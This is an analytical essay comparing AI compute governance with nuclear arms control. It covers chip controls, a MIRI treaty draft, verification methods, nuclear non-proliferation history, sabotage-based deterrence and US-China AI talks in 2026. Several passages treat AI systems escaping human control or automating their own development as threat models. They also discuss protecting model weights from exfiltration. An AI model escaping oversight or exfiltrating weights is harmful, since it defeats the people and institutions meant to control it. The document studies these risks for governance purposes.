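*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for treating chips like uranium. It argues that making chips and training models on them resembles mining and enriching uranium, because both are long, expensive processes that governments could monitor. A footnote adds that a chip is more like a centrifuge, since it does the processing, and that a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. Nuclear inspectors can track both the machines and the enriched uranium they produce, whereas AI inspectors would mostly have to track the machines rather than the models.

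Anyone who trains a frontier model needs advanced chips, but the number needed for a given capability keeps falling. An AI counterpart of the IAEA's "significant quantity", which is eight kilograms for plutonium, might be the number of chips that could train a dangerous model within a year. For a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train, that would be 79 H100s. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, the figure would be 26 after one year and 9 after two. The IAEA has never had to revise its plutonium figure that quickly.

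The supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of nuclear goods. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Horowitz and Kahn, who argue in AI Frontiers that AI has no input that others can be kept from getting, describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. Such a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the product elsewhere, and restricting exports gives customers a reason to develop substitutes. The gap between Nvidia and Huawei suggests that developing them will take years. In the longer run Horowitz and Kahn are probably right, because a chip cartel has to stay ahead of well-funded competitors, whereas a plutonium cartel only has to keep other states from building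 plants.

Chips are not radioactive, so border guards and inspectors have more trouble finding them than finding uranium. A large cluster is still conspicuous because of the power it uses. With cooling, 100,000 H100s draw something like 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Sixteen are much easier to hide, since they draw only about as much as ten electric kettles. Chips also leave no residue, which may matter more. Inspectors can detect uranium particles long after the equipment has gone, but they cannot tell from an empty hall what its chips computed. Chips are easier to count, however, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. A register of them would have far less error than the measurements of nuclear material at Rokkasho.

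Chips have a shorter useful life than plutonium, which also favours control, but better algorithms can offset this advantage by making old chips more useful. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that gets enough for a bomb can keep it indefinitely. Chips fail or become uneconomic within several years, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually lose computing capacity. But if the compute needed for a given task falls threefold a year, an H100 that survives for five years can then do what would have taken 243 of them at the start.

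Civilian demand is the greatest practical obstacle to controlling chips as governments control uranium. Power stations do not need highly enriched uranium, so governments can restrict it with little effect on civilian users. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in every sector. Hospitals, banks and universities use the same chips as frontier developers, so governments have to regulate what people do with chips, which is much harder to observe than who owns them.

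### Copies of a finished model

Nuclear accounting works because uranium atoms do not multiply, so if someone takes 25 kilograms, the store is 25 kilograms short. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, and an inventory would show nothing missing. Even if the thief returned the file, nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

Sastry and colleagues accept that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights. Unlike enriched uranium, weights can be sent over the internet, and someone with moderate skill can then use them without repeating the training that required so many chips.

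This is the most important difference between the two technologies because it limits what even perfect chip controls can achieve. Chip controls can keep the number of frontier developers small, which matters most for reducing the risk of loss of control, but they do little to prevent misuse of a published model. Afina and Lewis conclude that AI would be difficult, if not impossible, to contain. That is right for published models but too strong for models that only their developers hold.

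Sastry and colleagues draw the more practical lesson that developers need strong security and that governments should act before the weights of dangerous models spread. Because the files are large, limiting the speed of a data centre's outgoing connection can protect secret weights. At one megabit a second, the 1.4 terabytes of weights for Kimi K3 would take about 130 days to transfer. Such a limit has no effect on weights that a company has chosen to publish.

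### The agreement that MIRI researchers propose

Some researchers at MIRI, which thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction, have designed a treaty based on controlling chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 lists three limits on training computation. The last column below shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each limit, on the assumptions used earlier.

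| Rule | Compute | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval and monitoring above | 10²² FLOP | 18 days |
| No further training of an existing model above | 10²³ FLOP | 6 months |
| No training at all above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |

The limit on cluster size therefore helps enforce the main ban physically, while the lower limits depend more on developers reporting what they do. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would submit its code, data and compute estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, and a joint technical body could halt it.

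The ban would be strict enough to rule out training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could go on using existing models of that scale, including DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already suggested a ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation from 10²¹ FLOP and a yearly review. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model trained at that limit in late 2025 could match one that took nine times as much compute in 2023.

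Chip inspectors would also have far less time than nuclear inspectors. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in a month. Monthly visits would be useless against the smaller run, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips. They considered the objection that any country could break out quickly as long as the chips exist. Dismantling the chips and their factories might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but the world would lose AI services it already uses. Scher and colleagues therefore propose keeping the chips and relying on monitoring and enforcement.

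According to MIRI's summary, inspections made at short notice on suspicion need unanimous approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could apparently block a visit to its own sites, which looks like a weakness in the design. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries check on each other with their own intelligence agencies.

### Why the agreement also restricts research

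A ban on training runs above a fixed amount of compute weakens as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train such a model without permission. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, the same reduction would take two years.

The coalition could lower its limits to keep up, but at the threefold rate the limit of 16 chips would shrink to a single chip in two and a half years. MIRI estimates that most consumer computers have between a tenth and a third of the computing power of an H100, so the limit would have to cover them a year or two after that. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor people's own computers and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the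 transformer alone cut the compute requirement about sevenfold.

They therefore propose to restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many places. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. If the restrictions slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the four years would lengthen to 25. On this arithmetic, how long the agreement could last depends more on the research limits than on the choice of threshold.

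Restrictions on research are the hardest part to verify. A new training method is an idea, so it has no physical form to inspect, and work on it may look like ordinary programming. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews, protection for whistleblowers and intelligence work, and they think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. MIRI cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs use only methods on an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

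The list is probably the most useful of these checks, because it lets inspectors examine what a program does instead of what people know. It works only for methods used in a monitored run. Patel and Han's experiments on training data and model design, for example, used no more than 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the monitoring limit. Some methods show their benefits only at a large scale, and inspectors would be more likely to notice those.

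Counting experts has become less informative since the proposal appeared, because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. A small staff can achieve more, and interviewing every employee would not cover the work done by models. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate much of its own development, governments would have to use more invasive means to control the running of models as well as their training. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this point is near. The claim that the agreement would have been technically sufficient in November 2025 was plausible but is harder to defend a year later.

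American law also restricts nuclear research through the "born secret" rule, which MIRI cites as a precedent. But when a bomb design leaked, its readers still lacked the plutonium to build it. Under the proposed agreement, by contrast, the limits on chips keep working only as long as the limits on research hold.

### What inspectors could check today

Counting the chips in a known building requires no new technology, and it is now also possible to check roughly where a chip is. In December 2025 Nvidia said that it had built optional software that does this by measuring the delay in messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a message and its reply take ten milliseconds in total, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Nevada or Shanghai, but not which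 side of a border it is on.

It is much harder to establish what a chip is computing. One method is remote attestation, in which a chip sends a cryptographically signed statement about the software it is running. Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that remote attestation was in its early stages and would not be enough unless inspectors also knew where the chips were. They proposed starting with people on site, who would first determine whether the chips were training a model or running one. MIRI also suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, because large training runs require chips to exchange enormous amounts of data.

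*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven possible mechanisms, mostly from earlier work at MIRI. Some would change the chips themselves, for example with a built-in cap on the number of operations or a licence that the owner has to renew for the chip to keep working. Others, such as registers of chips and identity checks on buyers, are closer to existing practice. According to the paper, not all the mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that modify hardware. Building a mechanism into new chips would still leave the millions already in use without it.

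In 2023, Baker expressed "qualified optimism" about verifying limits on large-scale training, in research done mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. He argued that the foreseeable problems could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors had already managed. He roughly calculated that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards. But his argument required chip-checking methods that protected secrets, resisted tampering and had an acceptable cost, and nobody had such methods ready for general use when Scher and colleagues wrote.

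*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, also in AI Frontiers, proposes a less technical route, in which the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This could start sooner than a scheme that needs new chips, but the auditors would see almost everything a company wants to keep from its rivals. METR has shown that a company may admit an evaluator it trusts, though admitting inspectors who work with a rival government is a much larger step.

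### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a ban would require inspecting the sites of suspicious tremors. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

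Science could not determine the right number of inspections. Suppose there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. Seven inspections are more likely to detect a secret test, but they also give foreign inspectors more opportunities to spy. Daley calls each number a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

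Better instruments later removed much of the uncertainty about whether a suspicious tremor was a nuclear test. Baker reports that an international network designed to have 300 monitoring stations detected all six of North Korea's known tests. But better verification has not been enough to bring the comprehensive test ban of 1996 into force, because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

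Daley applies this to an agreement more modest than MIRI's, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance without promising to limit them. Covered companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with registers of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. He expects the familiar difficulties to make one another worse. More detailed records give more assurance but reveal more secrets, and hiding part of them leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more access. Better AI analysis of the records would catch more violations but also let a rival infer more about how the models work.

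Arms inspectors have found ways around similar problems. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, a soft cover hid the design of the warheads on a missile, because inspectors only needed to count them. But an inspector judging whether a training method is forbidden needs to know something about the method, and it may be impossible to hide the part a competitor would like to see. Daley's agreement is therefore much easier to verify than MIRI's limits on research, because it mainly concerns amounts of compute.

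### An "IAEA for AI"

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the IAEA as a model for AI. The agency does several jobs, and some would transfer better than others. Registering and inspecting large data centres would be fairly similar to its present work, as would investigating accusations. An intelligence agency that accuses a rival state may not convince anyone else, but a visit by international inspectors can make the finding credible.

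The IAEA also helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, which gives them a reason to join. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests sharing safe applications of AI in the same way. This offer may be more attractive than the nuclear one, because every country could use the applications. The IAEA's accounting of nuclear materials has no counterpart for AI models. Like the IAEA, an AI agency that detected a violation would not be able to punish it. The IAEA reports violations to the Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

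Afina and Lewis would rather learn from other bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in stages, and the international panel that assesses climate science. The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Horowitz and Kahn likewise prefer organisations that set standards. Much of this makes sense for AI products that companies want to sell openly. But a medicines regulator relies on companies applying for permission, and its methods can't show whether a foreign government is training a forbidden model.

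An AI agency would also have to change its rules much faster than the IAEA has. The IAEA was founded in 1957 and adopted the Additional Protocol forty years later, after Iraq had exposed the gap in its safeguards. Baker found that changes the agency could make by majority vote came years sooner than those each state had to ratify. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that the European Commission can already update the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of the European Parliament. MIRI's draft agreement would let the head of the technical body change important limits in an emergency for up to 30 days.

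The largest mismatch between nuclear safeguards and AI oversight is in which countries get inspected. IAEA safeguards apply fully to states without nuclear weapons. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors check only selected facilities under voluntary agreements, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes. An AI agency that inspected the United States and China on the same terms would miss most frontier AI development.

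The closer precedent is therefore the series of treaties in which Washington and Moscow inspected each other. Inspectors visited declared bases a fixed number of times a year, between 10 and 28 depending on the treaty, and each side used satellites to look for anything undeclared. Baker found no proven case in which either side secretly kept far more long-range weapons than these treaties allowed. But the inspections lasted only as long as both governments wanted them. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

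## Why states accepted nuclear limits, and whether AI gives them the same reasons

In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the first plan for controlling nuclear technology. In 1968 it co-sponsored a much narrower treaty, which nearly every country has since joined. The changes over those 22 years are some of the best evidence about when rivals will restrain a dangerous technology, though they come from a single case.

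### The plan to own every uranium mine

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, drafted by consultants including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and published in March 1946, doubted that inspection would be enough. If each state ran its own uranium mines and enrichment plants and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge what every plant was for. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that made fissile material. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended. States could still operate research reactors and do other work the consultants thought safe. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would not gain a decisive lead.

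President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Under the plan, the United States, which had about nine bombs, would stop making them and dispose of them only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out controls. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

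Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union refused because its leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. The order of the steps supports this. During the transition the Soviet Union would have opened its uranium deposits to foreigners and given up its own programme, while the Americans kept their bombs and would always know how to make more. Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the historian David Holloway doubts that an earlier or more generous approach would have changed his mind. The Soviet Union, as a closed police state, also had its own reasons to keep out foreign managers and inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy and political manoeuvring inside the United States.

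The dates suggest that Stalin had already decided. If so, a fairer timetable would have removed one Soviet objection and left the others. Well-drafted terms may likewise fail to persuade a government that is behind in AI to stop, because it may want to catch up before it negotiates.

### The bargain of 1968

By the 1960s the Soviet Union had caught up, and each superpower could destroy the other. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this mutual vulnerability made the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) possible, because both governments had more to fear from additional nuclear states than to gain from arming their allies. The Soviet government particularly wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands. The negotiations moved forward after the United States dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet that its NATO allies would have owned jointly.

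States that renounced the bomb and accepted safeguards got two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to help one another develop it. Article VI requires all members, including those with nuclear weapons, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. States also benefited from their neighbours renouncing the bomb, which may have mattered more than either promise. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

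Much of the pressure to comply came from outside the treaty. The United States promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, which reduced their need for bombs of their own. When South Korea began a weapons programme in the 1970s, American officials threatened to reconsider the whole relationship. They also made Taiwan stop its programme. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporters tightened their rules and created the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

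The nuclear states have only partly kept their promise to disarm. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but none of the five recognised nuclear states has given up its arsenal. The bargain has survived anyway, which suggests that its other benefits are enough to keep most members in it.

### Kennedy's forecast and the record since

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 had them. Nine have them today. This comparison makes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty look more effective than it was, because Kennedy was describing a danger he hoped to prevent, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb. About 30 states have at least explored building nuclear weapons. Ten have built them, and one of those, South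 Africa, dismantled them.

Four states built their first bomb after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside it at the time. North Korea, which cheated and then left, is the only one of the roughly 185 states that joined without nuclear weapons to have acquired them. The treaty may explain only part of this record, because governments that wanted a bomb had a reason not to sign. Brazil and Argentina joined only after giving up their nuclear ambitions, partly through an agreement to inspect each other.

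Political scientists have tried to separate the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty from that of the motives that led states to join it. Jo and Gartzke reported in 2007 that members were less likely to start a weapons programme, but that the treaty had not deterred proliferation worldwide. In 2016 Fuhrmann and Lupu accounted for each government's general willingness to join treaties, and still found that membership lowered the chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons. Other studies identify causes besides the treaty. Singh and Way found in 2004 that states facing serious military threats were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and Bleek and Lorber found in 2014 that a nuclear ally's promise of protection made this less likely. Miller argued the same year that sanctions had worked better than they seemed to. In his account, governments that depended on American trade and aid mostly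 gave up on nuclear weapons before sanctions were imposed, so the United States ended up punishing the few that the threat did not deter.

The treaty probably had some effect of its own, since Fuhrmann and Lupu's result holds up against the most obvious objection. Nobody can say confidently how large that effect was, because the statistics depend on the few states that built bombs. Alliances, the threat of sanctions and the cost of fissile material also discouraged states from building bombs, and the treaty may have worked partly by helping governments coordinate these pressures.

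### Withdrawal and bombing

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 but suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. The agreement collapsed in 2002, North Korea left the treaty in January 2003, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb. A member can build most of what it needs for a bomb and then leave on short notice. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, after North Korea had begun testing missiles again.

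Israel and the United States took a different approach to Iran, which is still a member, and bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in 2026 that their efforts to destroy the facilities and coerce Iran into negotiating away its programme had not succeeded so far. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. The bombing damaged buildings, but inspectors could no longer account for the uranium afterwards, so outsiders lost much of what they had known about the programme.

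Renouncing nuclear weapons has not always made governments safer. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, abandoned his nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels backed by NATO aircraft overthrew him in 2011. Nuclear weapons might not have protected either government, and Ukraine never had full control of the warheads. But officials in other countries have noticed these cases and are likely to bring them up if their state is asked to give up a decisive AI capability.

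By 2026 the limits on the largest arsenals had lapsed. Perry World House blames the failure to replace New START mainly on the war in Ukraine and US concern about China's growing arsenal. In March President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal. In May the NPT's five-yearly review conference ended without agreement for the third time in a row, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026), the conference also failed to address the links between AI and nuclear weapons.

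In November, Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin held the first three-way talks between their countries' leaders. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) mentioned agreements on nuclear risks. The Associated Press wrote in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026) that the meeting could prove a turning point in history or a soon-forgotten photo opportunity.

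These developments are bad for arms control between the nuclear powers, but the number of nuclear states has not changed for twenty years. Limits on who may have a technology have outlasted the limits that the leading states placed on themselves. Most proposals to stop superintelligence need the leading states to limit themselves.

### Conditions that made limits acceptable

States found nuclear limits easier to accept because people had seen the danger, rivals were vulnerable to each other, governments controlled the technology, and most civilian uses could continue without weapons material. AI meets some of these conditions much more fully than others.

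A near miss that frightened the superpowers' leaders personally seems to have done more to bring about nuclear limits than the destruction of two cities in another country. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and physicists in Moscow and Washington agreed about what a bomb would do, but the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy still failed less than a year and a half later. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 brought quicker results. The superpowers set up a hotline the following June and banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water in August.

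The publicly known AI incidents of 2026 were mostly break-ins and data breaches, which have alarmed officials but not killed large numbers of people. Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Hendrycks and colleagues write that before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that calculations put the risk below that. They fear that officials in an AI race could tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. The physicists could calculate the risk from known reactions, but no comparable theory exists for AI, so two governments could study the same model and honestly reach opposite conclusions.

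The United States and China are mutually vulnerable to some AI dangers but not to others. Criminals with open models can attack hospitals in either country, and an AI system that escaped control in one could harm the other. Rivals can cooperate against third parties even when they agree on little else. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), for example, reported in September that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. But the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that keeping the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this has little reason to give up its lead. Boudreaux and colleagues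 think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share a view of what stability in AI would look like.

The agreement that most resembles the NPT would therefore be one in which the United States and China keep dangerous models away from everyone else. The NPT did not require its main sponsors to give up any warheads, but China would have to give something up under the AI version, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. A limit on superintelligence, however, would bind the leading countries themselves. Its closest precedents are the American–Soviet arms treaties, the first of which dates from 1972, when neither side could hope to regain a decisive advantage.

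Governments also had more control over nuclear technology than they have over AI. Until 1964 the US government owned all the fissile material in the country, so it could make promises about that material and keep them. Private companies now lead AI development and have a great deal of money at stake. They can lobby against an agreement, which makes one harder to reach, but governments regularly make airlines and drug companies obey international rules. Perry World House adds that commercial development helps negotiators because some of the industry's standards and testing methods are already public, so an agreement can refer to them more easily than to secret military programmes.

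AI meets the last condition, separable civilian use, least well. A country that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear electricity, but a country that gave up frontier models might fall behind in medicine, research and industry. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, tries to recreate the nuclear bargain. It is named after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme, which spread civilian reactors. Member states would regulate frontier development at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and restrict supplies of essential inputs to non-members. Members without their own frontier companies would get access to AI services instead of the means to build them. A supplier could cut off those services overnight, which it cannot do with a running reactor. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a club of advanced states would divide the world into those with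 the technology and those without, a complaint that many countries also make about the NPT.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals will not agree to limits, fear of each other might still restrain them. Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction on this idea. A state that bids for superintelligence could lose control of the system and endanger every other state, or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage will not make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation and that rivals need only recognise it.

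They describe a ladder of measures, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. spying on a developer's messages, devices and buildings;
2. covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
4. missile or bomb attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

A state could try to protect its chips by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, while spies and hackers could still get in. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections,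 so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers.

Nuclear deterrence threatens a far heavier punishment. Let *V* be what a state would gain from a successful bid, *C* what it would lose from a failed one, and *q* the chance that its rival stops it. The bid is worth making if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *qC*, or *q* < *V* ÷ (*V* + *C*).

A 1% chance of failure is enough to deter a state that would lose its cities if it failed and values them at 99 times the prize. If the state would lose only a data centre, and the prize is worth nine times as much, the chance of failure has to exceed 90% to deter it. The chance has to be higher still if the state fears that its rival will succeed first, because it could then lose by holding back too.

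To stop a state's bid, its rival has to notice it in time, decide to act, and succeed. For a 90% chance of stopping it, each step needs a probability of about 97%. At 80% each, the chance is only 51%. The state can also try again, and if each attempt has an independent 90% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 41%. Sabotage would probably make the state more careful next time, and if the state has stored copies of its model weights elsewhere, it can resume from those.

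Nuclear deterrence has had some fairly clear thresholds, such as the launch of a missile. Hendrycks and colleagues would have states act against "destabilizing" AI projects, mainly fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of copies of a model design its successor. But automation increases gradually. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, was unsure whether the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones. That would reduce misunderstandings, but governments would first have to agree on which projects count as dangerous.

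Large AI projects are hard to hide. Satellites can find big data centres, and Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied. Such inspections are still speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspecting system. A self-improvement loop leaves no fallout to detect, and there will be less time to notice it if progress speeds up.

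The threat also has to be believable. Threats of cyberattack are believable because states already carry out such attacks, and the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed state is less believable. Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and it joined the United States in bombing Iran, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They did not go ahead, even though China had no bomb yet. A Chinese leader who ordered a missile strike on a data centre in Texas would risk a nuclear war, so American leaders might doubt the threat and go on building.

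The proposal also encourages haste more than nuclear deterrence does. A country with missiles on submarines can wait, because it can retaliate even after a surprise attack. But a country that fears a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, so it has a reason to strike early on uncertain evidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend deterrence largely by comparing it with the alternatives. They think a hands-off policy would arm terrorists, a voluntary pause would collapse because armies want the capabilities it forbids, and an American project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke the sabotage they describe. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja made a similar case to critics in their 2025 article *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The prediction that rivals will spy on and disrupt each other's projects is convincing. It is much less clear that this will reliably stop a determined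 state, and the plan needs inspections and agreed thresholds, which depend on much of the cooperation that deterrence was supposed to replace.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China's foreign ministry confirmed in May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The United States kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Four days later, the presidents met at the White House. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American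 leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The White House then published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing models (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

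Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major operation without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this agreement. It says Xi called for more communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, which is much vaguer. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement, also without details.

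| Commitment | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A government dialogue on AI | Written statements from both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | A White House fact sheet |
| Exchange of testing methods | A speech by Bessent, as an expectation |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

The written commitments all concern communication. None limits what either country may build, and the two governments do not seem to have signed a joint text. The military promise would be the most substantial if it were in writing, though it may also be among the easiest to make. Perry World House observes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, without formally renouncing them. The value of such a promise depends on details that nobody has published, because a human with thirty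 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation also counts as "involved".

Exchanging test methods may be hard. In a 2024 study summarised by Hatz, Jeffrey Ding examined American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China on nuclear safety. He found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. Sharing a test of whether a model can design a pathogen carries the same risk, because the other side would learn what to look for.

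The United States was also tightening its chip controls during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that remote access "has been curtailed". If the rules work, China will have much less foreign computing power than analysts had expected. Beijing could see this as an American attempt to stay ahead while discussing safety, much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan.

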